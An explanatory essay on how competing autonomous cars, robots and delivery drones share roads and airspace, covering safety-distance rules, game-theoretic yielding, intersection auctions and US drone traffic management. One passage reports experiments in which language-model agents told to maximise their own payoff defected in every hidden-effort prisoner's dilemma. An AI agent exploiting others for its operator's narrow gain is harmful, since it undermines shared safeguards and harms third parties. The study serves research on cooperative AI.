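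Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. In the earlier example with the brakes swapped, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4. The rear car would stop after 39 m and the front car after 50, so the formula requires no gap. But the rear car is still speeding up during its reaction time while the front car is slowing down, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 m to avoid hitting the front car before they stop. They fixed this easily by adding a term for such cases, but the problem of unknown brakes is not easy to fix.

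A firm that picks its own numbers may pick convenient ones, as it may when deciding what speed is reasonable in heavy rain. If Firm B assumes that cars in front never brake harder than 6 m/s², its safe gap in the first example falls from 43 m to 35 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values because they determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions that a car's safety model must make about other road users in common situations. When the car follows another vehicle, the model must assume a maximum for how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. For a pedestrian on a crossing, it must assume limits on the pedestrian's speed, changes of direction and reaction time. These limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as behaviour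 that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. Germany's rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would raise the gap in the first example to 48 m.

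Where no regulator has set limits on the behaviour a car must allow for, engineers can derive them from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) does this with a public dataset, following the IEEE method. But data can't determine how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it. In the studies that IEEE collected, pedestrians on crossings averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, while one maximum for people running across a junction was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A car that allowed for that speed from every pedestrian at the kerb would hardly move.

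IEEE has since approved an amendment and a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, to applying the assumptions. The standard's working group warns on its page, IEEE's *WG*, that the standard doesn't cover perception or prediction errors or guarantee that the whole system is safe.

Two cars that meet the same standard are also not guaranteed to be safe with each other, as Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*. They consider a regulator that publishes a reference car and lets each firm test its own car against it. Each firm can keep its design secret and all of them face the same test, but cars that pass can still crash into each other.

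Suppose that all cars drive at 20 m/s with gaps of 20 m and take half a second to react, during which they travel 10 m. Once they start braking, the reference car needs 33 m to stop, Firm A's car 40 m and Firm B's car 25 m.

| Rear car | Front car | Distance the rear car needs | Distance it has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference | 10 + 40 = 50 m | 20 + 33 = 53 m | Safe |
| Reference | B | 10 + 33 = 43 m | 20 + 25 = 45 m | Safe |
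| A | B | 10 + 40 = 50 m | 20 + 25 = 45 m | Collision |

Li and colleagues conclude that a stricter test would have to require a car to brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car. The car would also have to stop no later than the slowest-stopping reference car, unless it could safely follow even the strongest braker that might exist. Both A and B fail this test. The regulator can admit either one by adding it to the reference set, but not both, so it has to decide whether strong or weak brakes will be normal on its roads. The rule works for a simple queue of cars, but Li and colleagues say finding good reference sets for more complicated traffic remains an open problem.

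### Planning for anything another car could do

Reachability analysis makes fewer assumptions about other drivers. It computes every place another vehicle could physically reach at each future moment, and the car plans a path that avoids all of them. The method doesn't require the other driver to be sensible or obey the law, but it does assume limits on how hard the other vehicle can brake, accelerate and turn.

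These sets grow quickly. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² could be anywhere on a 22 m stretch of road after two seconds, and anywhere on a stretch of almost 50 m after three. If it can also accelerate sideways at 3 m/s², it could be 6 m to the left or right after two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Every oncoming car on an ordinary two-lane road could therefore reach the space that a driverless car needs, so a driverless car that had to avoid all such space would have to pull over until the road was empty.

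Planners can keep the sets small by looking less far ahead, but *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) warns that relying on this makes a planner brittle. According to Li and colleagues, exact methods also become too slow to be practical as the number of vehicles grows. Approximate methods can run in real time on a moving car, but their errors build up, so they work only over short periods.

Another way to shrink the sets is to assume that other drivers obey some of the law, for example by staying on their own side of the road. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to check the decisions of a language model that drives a car, and always keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve. Its guarantee covers every behaviour of other road users that fits the traffic rules and models it assumes, so it may not cover a drunk driver on the wrong side of the road.

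Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, shrink the set of places a nearby vehicle could reach by watching how its driver behaves. Their program starts with an estimated range of how the driver might accelerate, brake and steer. Whenever the driver goes outside that range, the program widens it and recalculates where the vehicle could go. The car plans a normal path and a backup path that avoids everywhere the other vehicle could go. In simulations and experiments with real vehicles, this made driving more efficient and comfortable while maintaining safety.

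The program may react too late if a driver who has been calm for ten minutes brakes as hard as possible, because it widens the range only after it detects the braking. Yang and colleagues note that the starting estimate can include the worst case, but this brings back the large sets they wanted to avoid.

### Dividing the burden of yielding

So far the car has treated other drivers as hazards to allow for. But drivers also respond to each other, so a car that never expects anyone to make room will have trouble merging into dense traffic. Game theory offers a way to plan for these responses.

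Suppose two cars meet where a street narrows. They can pass safely only if the distances they move aside add up to at least 1 m. If car A moves *x* metres and car B moves *y* metres, the shared constraint is *x* + *y* ≥ 1. The verge is rough, so let the penalty for moving aside be *x*² for A and *y*² for B.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Normally each agent's options are fixed in advance, but in a generalised Nash equilibrium they depend on what the others do. For example, if B moves over by 0.3 m, A must move over by at least 0.7 m. At equilibrium, each agent makes the best choice that the others' choices leave open to it.

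At the narrowing, A and B can each move 0.5 m, A can move 0.9 m and B 0.1 m, or B can move the full 1 m. Every split that adds up to exactly 1 m is an equilibrium, because neither car can move less without breaking the safety rule and neither gains by moving more. These equilibria are equally safe, but they divide the burden differently.

The cars can collide if they choose different equilibria. For example, if each predicts that the other will move over by a metre, both drive straight ahead. A car that moves its fair share, 0.5 m, will still be hit if the other doesn't move. The mathematics describes choices that satisfy the shared constraint but includes no mechanism to make an agent satisfy it.

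Programs need a way to pick one equilibrium. A common method uses Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty for violating the shared constraint. Each car keeps moving over until moving another centimetre would be worse for it than the penalty. If both face the same penalty, each moves 0.5 m. *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) lets the penalties differ. A single number between 0 and 1 sets the first agent's share, and the other agent takes the rest. At the narrowing, a share of 0.05 would mean A moves 5 cm and B moves 95 cm.

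They tested this in a simulation where a human and a robot carried a 3 m load past obstacles. The simulated human followed a set route with random variations and ignored the robot. The robot planned as if the human would take a certain share of the responsibility. They ran each setting 200 times and counted a run as a success if the pair and their load cleared every obstacle.

| Human's assumed share | Runs that succeeded |
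|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 71.5% |
| 50% | 59.5% |

A robot that expects the human to make an equal effort waits for a correction that never comes. A robot that expects almost no help acts sooner, and in these runs it also needed slightly less acceleration on average. The simulation differs quite a bit from road traffic, and the robot could do most of the correcting because it was faster and more agile than the human. Even at the best setting, a quarter of the runs failed. Still, the result supports the cautious approach of RSS, in which a car fulfils its own duty first and doesn't count on help.

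Other recent research assumes more cooperative drivers. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) put an automated Renault Zoé on a closed test track with a human driver in a second car. Both approached a junction without traffic lights and turned left across each other's path. The Zoé's program searched for a pair of manoeuvres where neither driver would gain by deviating, and found one in under 50 milliseconds. In one trial the Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s and let the human cross first. In another it crossed while the human was still far away.

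The program worked out the human driver's manoeuvre by assuming that the driver gives safety, comfort and travel time about the same weights as the program uses. That assumption is reasonable for a willing participant on a test track. Neither scenario that Naidja and colleagues describe includes a driver who refuses to give way, and the method so far handles only two cars.

*PDO-Split* (Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) made the calculation fast enough for larger groups, including six vehicles merging on a ramp and eight racing cars. The method relies on drivers having mostly the same interests. Everyone on a ramp wants to avoid a crash, and they compete only over smaller things such as who gets ahead. The method may fail to converge when the competition outweighs the common interest, which is also when drivers are least likely to yield.

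Most of these methods guarantee safety only once the agents have reached an equilibrium. *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) presents a procedure that also keeps the shared constraint satisfied while the agents are still approaching one. It selects the equilibrium in which all agents have the same Lagrange multiplier on the shared constraint, which at the narrowing is 0.5 m each. But all the agents must agree to run the procedure, follow it, and share their multipliers with their neighbours, and rival firms' cars may do none of these.

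Cars can also settle who yields by following a convention, but they must all follow the same one. Li and colleagues simulated delivery robots in a warehouse. Each robot stopped when another occupied certain squares ahead of it, and designs differed in which squares they checked. Of 256 possible designs, 38 worked well when every robot used the same design. Most of these yielded either to robots on their left or to robots on their right, and mixing the two kinds made collisions unavoidable. The largest group of designs that could safely share the warehouse had only five members.

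On the road, unless cars can pay for priority, traffic law usually supplies the convention. A sign at the narrowing can give one direction priority and require the other car to yield, so neither has to guess what the other prefers. RSS similarly makes the rear car responsible for the gap. The car with priority still has to watch whether the other one stops. If the other car doesn't stop, RSS requires the car with priority to brake if there is room. If there isn't room, the car with priority can guarantee only that the crash won't be its fault.

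## Sharing an intersection by reservation and auction

A priority sign sets who goes first regardless of how much each driver would lose by waiting. If every car could communicate with the intersection, a program there could assign each one a time to cross and charge for times that several cars request. Designing the rules for such a program is a problem in mechanism design, which Ghoroghi describes as game theory in reverse because the designer starts from the desired outcome, such as the crossing order with the lowest total loss from waiting.

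### Reserving space and time

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a reservation system for intersections in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004). They gave the full design in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008).

An approaching car sends a reservation request to a program called the intersection manager. The request includes the car's arrival time and speed, where it is going, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the crossing moment by moment. If the car would need a tile that another car has reserved for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends the car its exit lane and instructions for how to accelerate while crossing.

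Suppose a northbound car has reserved the centre tile from 10.0 to 10.4 seconds past the minute. An eastbound car that would reach the tile at 10.2 seconds is refused, so it slows down and asks again for 10.5. A car must never enter without a confirmed reservation, so a lost message delays it but can't cause a crash.

The manager processes requests in the order they arrive. In early simulations, this let cars further back in a lane book tiles that the car at the front needed, which held up the whole lane. The manager can't see where the cars are, and they might misreport their positions if asked, so it estimates each car's distance from the arrival time and speed in its request. A car that expects to arrive in five seconds at 10 m/s is about 50 m away. After refusing that car, the manager also refuses any car in the lane that seems to be further back, until it grants a request from that lane.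 Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no incentive to misreport their arrival time or speed. This seems right, because a car can't use a reservation for the wrong moment.

In simulations of an intersection with three lanes in each direction, the average delay reached only about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. In a simpler test with one lane each way, the heaviest traffic overwhelmed every traffic light tested, while a reservation system with four tiles added less than a tenth of a second of delay per car.

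These results are from 2008 and depend on almost every car being automated. With many human drivers, the system did little better than traffic lights. When 5% of drivers were human, a version that let automated cars cross on red cut the average delay sharply, but in light traffic the humans waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights.

In later research, *D-HAL* (2023) applies machine learning to how cars interact at intersections. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) still assumes that all vehicles will be automated and able to communicate with the road infrastructure.

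### Paying for other people's delay

First come, first served ignores urgency, so an empty van may cross ahead of a car running late to the airport. Vasirani and Ossowski therefore added bidding in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), and Stone also worked on auctions with Dustin Carlino and Stephen Boyles.

Suppose cars from three firms reach an intersection together and only one can cross in each time slot. Each slot of waiting costs firm A 9, firm B 6 and firm C 2. The cheapest order is A, B, C. A doesn't wait, B waits one slot at a cost of 6, and C waits two slots at a cost of 4, for a total of 10. The intersection manager doesn't know these costs, so it has to ask the firms. If priority were free, every firm would overstate its cost of waiting.

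The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism makes each firm pay for the delay its car causes the others. To find A's payment, the manager compares what B and C lose with and without A. Without A, B would cross at once and C would wait one slot, losing 2. With A present, B and C lose 10 in total, so A pays the difference of 8.

| Firm | Others' loss without this car | Others' loss with it | Payment | Own waiting cost | Total cost to the firm |
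|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Firm A might try to lower its bill by reporting a cost of 5. It would then cross second and pay only 2 for delaying C, but waiting would cost it 9, for a total of 11 instead of 8. Firm B might report 10 to cross first. It would then pay 9 for delaying A and 2 for delaying C, which is also 11 instead of 8.

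Neither lie works because, to move up one place, a firm must pay exactly what the overtaken car reports it would lose. Paying is worthwhile only if the firm would lose more by staying behind, and a firm that reports honestly gets every place worth buying and no others. As Ghoroghi notes, honesty is the best choice under VCG regardless of what the other firms do or what anyone believes about them.

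Safety depends on the manager refusing to give two cars the same tile at the same time and on each car obeying its slot, not on the payments. If A lied about its costs, the cars would cross in a more expensive order but just as safely. Even if every firm told the truth and paid in full, a car could still hit another by ignoring its slot.

### Entering without a reservation

The manager refuses a car by sending it a message, but nothing physical stops the car from driving in anyway. A city-controlled speed limiter, by contrast, can prevent speeding.

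If C's car enters while A's car holds the tiles, A's car would brake on an ordinary road but may not in Dresner and Stone's system, where cars ignore other vehicles inside the intersection. They do this because the manager sends cars past each other so closely that a normal crossing would look like an imminent collision.

Dresner and Stone simulated a related failure, in which a car suddenly stops in a busy intersection. They reported the results in the 2008 article and in a shorter paper, *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008). These are the average numbers of cars that crashed, including the first.

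| Manager's response | 3 lanes in each direction | 6 lanes in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Refuses all new requests | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also sends a stop signal that every car receives | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The manager can't reliably cancel reservations it has already granted, because a self-interested car has no reason to acknowledge a cancellation. The manager can only refuse new requests and warn all the cars, and it has to detect a problem before it can do either. In the simulations, the crashed car reported itself immediately, but an intruder probably wouldn't. Cameras could detect an intruder, but probably more slowly, and a five-second delay did about as much harm in the simulations as having no car receive the stop signal.

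Dresner and Stone argue that the system could still make roads safer. Even if each accident involved about three cars instead of one, a 70% cut in accidents would offset this, and they cite a report that driver error causes over 95% of accidents. Their argument is plausible for mechanical failures, but it doesn't cover firms that program their cars to break the rules.

The auction creates a new reason to enter without a reservation. If A's car does this and gets across safely, A avoids a bill of 8. The risk of a crash should discourage this in heavy traffic but would do little at three in the morning. By Becker's condition, if cameras identify nine intruders in ten, a fine of 9 is just enough to deter A. If they identify only one in five, the fine must exceed 40. Fortunately, an intersection is much easier to watch than a whole road network.

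### Limits of the auction

The three firms pay 10 in total. If the city keeps this money, they lose 20 altogether, half of it from waiting. The city can't simply return each firm's payment, because the firms would then have no reason to report honestly. A refund preserves that reason only if a firm's own report can't affect the amount it gets back.

With three cars, the manager can make such a refund by giving each firm the smaller of the other two firms' reported costs. A and B get 2 each and C gets 6, which adds up to exactly 10. With only two cars, no refund of this kind always returns all the money.

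The refund also creates an opportunity for fraud. C gets 6 back after losing only 4 by waiting, so it profits from turning up. Suppose firm A invents a fourth car that claims to lose nothing by waiting, so it goes last and pays nothing. With four cars, each car's refund is half the sum of the smaller costs in each pair of other cars, so the imaginary car collects 5. The refund for A's real car falls from 2 to 1, which leaves A 4 better off.

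False identities could cause trouble even without refunds. In the reservation protocol that Vasirani and Ossowski use, the manager deletes a driver's old reservation when that driver requests a new one. By inventing drivers, a firm could hold several slots and choose between them later. The manager therefore needs proof that each request comes from a real car.

VCG also protects only against firms that lie separately. If B agreed to report 3 instead of 6, the crossing order and B's costs would stay the same, but A's bill would fall from 8 to 5. A could share the saving with B. The manager would have trouble noticing, since 3 is a believable cost.

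If A and B were cars in one fleet, their owner could do this without a secret agreement. The city could remove the incentive by treating the fleet as a single bidder and charging it 4 for making C wait two slots. But two independent firms would then save money by posing as one, since they pay 10 when they bid separately.

VCG can also need outside money when cars trade slots they already own. Suppose B holds the first slot and A the second. They should swap if A would lose more by waiting than B, but A has a reason to understate its loss and B to overstate its own. VCG would get honest reports by charging A the 6 that B loses and paying B the 9 that A saves, but someone else would have to supply the remaining 3.

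Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that changing the payment rule can't solve this problem. As Ghoroghi summarises their theorem, when two parties have private information, no mechanism for trade between them can achieve all of the following:

- Honesty is each party's best choice, given what it believes about the other.
- Every worthwhile trade happens.
- The trade needs no outside money.
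- Both parties are willing to take part.

The theorem requires uncertainty about whether the trade is worthwhile. If everyone knew that A always loses more than 7 by waiting and B always loses less, a fixed price of 7 would work.

A city avoids the theorem if it owns the slots and requires every car to take part. It couldn't rely on volunteers, because if B had arrived first, it would have crossed for free under first come, first served, but it would have to pay 8 in the auction.

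Selling priority also raises a question of fairness, because the auction measures urgency in money. A nurse who is late for a shift may bid less than an executive on the way to lunch because the nurse has less to spend. Letting the executive cross first would be economically efficient, but many people would object to it on a public road. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) uses auction-based intersections as its main case for examining such issues. A city could give everyone equal credits instead of taking money, but firms would then have to decide whether to save credits for later trips, and the simple argument for honest bidding would no longer hold.

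### When the manager can't see what matters

In the example, the manager sees everything relevant to safety and can charge whatever the calculation requires. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when the manager can't. They borrow from economics the idea of an incomplete contract, one that can't specify the right action for every situation, perhaps because nobody foresaw the situation or nobody can prove what happened.

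Suppose two firms use the intersection and each can spend 2 a week on cleaning its car's sensors. Clean sensors on either car prevent collisions and save each firm 1.5. A firm that cleans therefore loses 0.5, but the two firms together gain 1. The manager detects when a car crosses but not whether its sensors are clean, so it has to charge the same fee either way, and the fee can't make cleaning worthwhile.

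Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the average difference between the best possible total welfare and the welfare in the best equilibrium among self-interested agents. They prove that, under their assumption about incomplete contracts, no available mechanism can close this gap.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that, under every available mechanism, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. In those situations even the best equilibrium is worse than the best outcome, and in no situation can an equilibrium be better. Averaged over all situations, even the best equilibrium must therefore be worse than the best outcome.

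It therefore matters how often the assumption is true. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in strict social dilemmas if cheating leaves the same evidence as cooperating, as with the sensors, or if the gain from cheating exceeds the largest reward or penalty available. They acknowledge that it fails when contracts can cover everything relevant, or when payments for the right outcome have no limit. In the example, a mechanic who inspected the sensors would remove the problem. The paper says no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate the loss, while the ICML conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says no "common" mechanism can, which seems the safer wording.

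Their remedy is a prosocial agent, which maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. Cleaning the sensors lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the total by 1, so the agent will do it if λ is above 0.5.

Experiments tested the idea on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o. In one scenario, two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud, and outsiders can't see how much effort each puts in. The agents could negotiate a contract, which a program then enforced as far as it could. The table gives the average share of runs that reached the best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort.

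| | Told to maximise own payoff | No added instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

When effort wasn't hidden, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts fell from 60 percentage points to 16, which could have been chance. This fits the theory. But the prosocial agents' near-perfect scores mainly show that the models followed an instruction to maximise the group's payoff. Contracts also raised the success of models given neither the selfish nor the prosocial instruction from 9% to 87% (middle column), a better result for contracts than the paper's title suggests.

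Some contracts also failed in a second experiment, in which agents shared a fishing lake. The lake replenished itself at a known rate, so the agents could in principle have written an ideal contract, but they often set catch limits far too low and rarely renegotiated them.

### Each firm chooses its own agent

Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict social dilemma, every agent does better when all cooperate than when all defect. But each firm chooses only its own agent. In the sensor example, the two firms' weekly gains depend on their choices as follows.

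| | B uses a prosocial agent | B uses a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| A uses a prosocial agent | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 0.5, B gains 1.5 |
| A uses a selfish agent | A gains 1.5, B loses 0.5 | Both gain 0 |

Firm A earns 0.5 more with a selfish agent than with a prosocial one, whichever kind firm B uses. The prosocial agents would solve the dilemma over cleaning, but the firms face the same dilemma when they choose their agents.

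Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code and deal only with those they can verify are prosocial. This could make prosocial agents profitable, because selfish ones would find no partners. The approach would be hard to use at an intersection, where cars can't choose whom they meet. A city could admit only certified agents, but somebody would then have to enforce prosociality as another shared constraint. An inspector with enough access to check a car's software might find it easier to check its sensors.

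AI developers could instead train all their models to be prosocial, which would give firms less choice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* says such training can help when model providers and users choose to deploy it. But a firm may also be able to override it. GPT-4o reached the best outcome in 44% of the prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort when it had no contract or added instructions, and in none of them when it was told to maximise its own payoff.

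*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that cooperation can spread. In a repeated, team-based prisoner's dilemma, one aligned agent could pass cooperative behaviour on to untrained agents through conversation. This is encouraging for agents that work together for a long time, but less relevant to cars that meet for three seconds and exchange only booking requests, or to agents whose owners have told them to exploit others.

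Prosocial agents may also care about too narrow a group, and they are safe only for the people in it. If two firms' agents maximise the firms' combined profit, they have a reason to raise prices together. At an intersection, such agents might agree to spend less on a precaution that protects only pedestrians.

Another approach is to give selfish agents a mediator, a neutral program that acts for those that delegate a decision to it. *CoopEval* (2026) tests mediators, among other mechanisms, on language models. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight arrangements in a simulated market of 18 self-interested trading agents and gradually added cheats. If both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could take the other's goods without delivering its own. Honest agents earned 29% more with the mediator than with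 communication alone. Two schemes in which agents had to pay to punish cheats or file complaints did worse than communication alone. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the exact ranking may not hold up.

The mediator works because it carries out the trade itself. The equivalent at an intersection would be a manager that drives each car across, so no car could disobey. Dresner and Stone decided against central control, partly because a single failure could then affect every vehicle. Rival firms would also have to let someone else's software drive their cars, and they would presumably want to know who would be liable for a crash.

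## Delivery drones of competing companies in the same airspace

Delivery drones in the United States have no equivalent of the single intersection manager that gives Dresner and Stone's cars permission to cross. Air traffic controllers don't direct drones at low altitude, so each company plans its flights around those its rivals have already registered. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, calls this system unmanned aircraft system traffic management, or UTM. It covers flights up to 400 feet (about 120 m), mainly by drones that fly beyond their operator's line of sight.

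The companies remove conflicts between their flight plans before take-off, which is called strategic deconfliction. They follow ASTM International's standard F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021).

### One flight from plan to landing

Suppose Firm A has to fly a meal 3 km to a customer at 15 m/s, which takes 200 seconds. A's service provider, which may be another company or A itself, runs planning software that describes the flight as a chain of boxes in the air, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time.

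If A divides the route into ten boxes, the drone spends 20 seconds in each. A adds 10 seconds before and after to allow for wind and a late departure, so it holds each box for 40 seconds. A single box around the route would close all of it for 220 seconds.

The provider then checks a shared index for other providers with plans nearby. The index stores only the rough location of each plan and its provider's contact details, so A's provider gets the exact boxes from those providers. Two plans conflict if a box in one touches or overlaps a box in the other at the same time.

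If A's drone leaves at 14:00, it needs the sixth box from 14:01:30 to 14:02:10. Firm B has already registered a flight through the same spot from 14:02:00 to 14:02:40. The times overlap by 10 seconds, so A has to change its plan. It can leave 75 seconds later, fly higher or fly around the spot. F3548 leaves that choice to the companies. If A finds no free route, its provider can't accept the flight.

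A has to give way here if B's flight has equal or higher priority. Under F3548, the regulator sets the priority levels and decides whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If overlap isn't allowed, the flight that was planned first keeps the space. If A were carrying a defibrillator and had higher priority, A could keep its plan, and B would have to change its own before take-off.

B might also change its plan while A's provider is checking for conflicts. Each plan therefore has a version number that changes with every edit, and A's provider must show the index that it used the latest versions. The index is a limited checkpoint because it can confirm that A's provider has seen B's plan, but A's provider decides whether the two plans conflict.

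During the flight, the provider compares the drone's reported position with its boxes. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, quote the requirement that a drone stay inside them for at least 95% of its flight time. A's drone could therefore spend 10 of its 200 seconds outside. The requirement doesn't limit how far it can stray, and B's box could be a metre away. Xue and colleagues conclude that providers should consider leaving buffers between flights.

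If the drone leaves its boxes, the provider adds new ones to cover where it might go and warns the providers of nearby flights. If it doesn't return within a set time, it loses its normal status for the rest of the flight. Other companies must plan around the drone in the meantime. This is the safe response, but a firm could gain space by straying deliberately. F3548 provides for a service that tracks each operator's record and notifies the operator if its flights stray too often, but any penalty has to come from elsewhere.

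The system thus relies on each drone or its operator to report the drone's position. It also relies on operators to comply, because no provider can physically keep a rival's drone inside its boxes.

### Shared flights near Dallas

Manna and Wing made the first commercial flights under this system in the Dallas area on 25 June 2024, with ANRA Technologies as a service provider (Butterworth-Hayes, *One year on*). The FAA accepted the deconfliction services of Wing and Zipline that July, and those of DroneUp and ANRA in the autumn. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a US paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reports that twelve providers had signed the network's governance agreement by June 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that Airspace Link received its FAA letter of acceptance that September (*Airspace Link receives FAA approval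 for UTM service provision*) and that OneSky also has one.

Joining is voluntary, but operators have a commercial reason to do it. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, a letter of acceptance is not a certificate, but it lets operators count their use of the service as a safety measure when they apply to fly beyond line of sight. An operator that stays out presumably has to convince the FAA in some other way that its drones won't hit anyone else's.

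The best published figures come from Flytrex, a delivery company that has shared airspace with Wing since May 2025. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and Flytrex counted no airspace conflicts. The wider network had 17 providers and operators by then.

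The results are encouraging, but having no conflicts in 8,000 flights is still consistent with a true conflict rate of up to about one in 2,700 flights (at 95% confidence). The figures also leave out how many plans the companies had to change, so they don't show how much the system had to do to prevent conflicts.

Accounts differ on how automatic the process is. Flytrex says drones adjust their routes without manual coordination between companies. But *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by the non-profit research organisation CNA, says that operators in the Dallas area resolved conflicts manually, case by case. The practice may have changed since.

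Butterworth-Hayes found no major safety incidents in the network's first year. In a few cases, a provider's system failed and other companies couldn't get new flights authorised. Stopping new flights is safer than letting them take off unchecked, but it means one firm's system failure can prevent its competitors from starting new flights.

The companies also write some of the rules. Each provider that signs the governance agreement has representatives on the committees that run the network, while the FAA and NASA only observe. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from DroneUp, describes two priority levels that providers had to support by March 2026. An operator that wants high priority must justify it to the operations committee, and its flights may then override low-priority flights, including those already in the air. Competitors therefore help decide which flights get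 high priority, although under F3548 the regulator or its delegate sets priorities.

### The proposed federal rules

In August 2025 the FAA proposed permanent rules to replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond line of sight. Part 108 would cover the operators, and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply their automated data services, including strategic deconfliction and flight monitoring.

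Under Part 108, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, a company would need a permit for lower-risk work such as parcel delivery, or a certificate for riskier operations that use larger fleets, or heavier or faster drones. The people overseeing the flights wouldn't need pilot's licences, but the company would be responsible for training them, much as California now holds the manufacturer responsible for a driverless car's violations. The company would also have to send the FAA monthly flight data and report events such as unplanned landings and loss of control.

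Part 146 would require service providers to obtain FAA certification instead of a letter of acceptance. An operator could still provide its own services if it met the same requirements. The FAA would set broad performance requirements, and companies would meet many of them by following FAA-approved industry standards, so the industry would still write much of the technical detail. The industry also helped shape the proposal. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Wing and Amazon Prime Air sat on the advisory committee whose recommendations formed its basis.

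The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review the next day (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, the companies share airspace under their own agreement and the FAA's individual approvals.

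Europe's system, U-space, is more centralised. ANRA's chief executive, Amit Ganjoo, told Butterworth-Hayes that Europe also holds providers to a somewhat higher standard for certification, so it will probably have fewer. The technical steps could be much the same, because European guidance names F3548 as a possible way to comply, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2023).

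### Booking early and booking too much

Allocating airspace first come, first served favours companies that know their flights in advance. A pharmacy can file tomorrow's flights for repeat prescriptions tonight, while a restaurant gets an order minutes before its drone leaves. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that some people consider the rule fair because everyone has the same chance to be first, although it disadvantages operators who have to plan at short notice. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites research in which some fleets had longer delays than others depending on when they filed.

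F3548 doesn't require fairness, so a company loses little by reserving too much. If the pharmacy doesn't know whether a parcel will be ready at 14:00 or 14:15, it can reserve the route for both times and everything in between. On a route like Firm A's, it would hold each box for 15 minutes and 40 seconds instead of 40 seconds. The restaurant's drone would have to wait or fly around an empty corridor.

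Larger boxes also make it easier for a drone to stay inside them for the required 95% of its flight. ASTM intends boxes to be as small as safety allows, but Xue and colleagues found no requirement on how to construct them apart from the 95% rule. A large reservation is more likely to conflict with existing plans, which discourages later filers from reserving too much airspace, but the first company to file has no existing plans to avoid.

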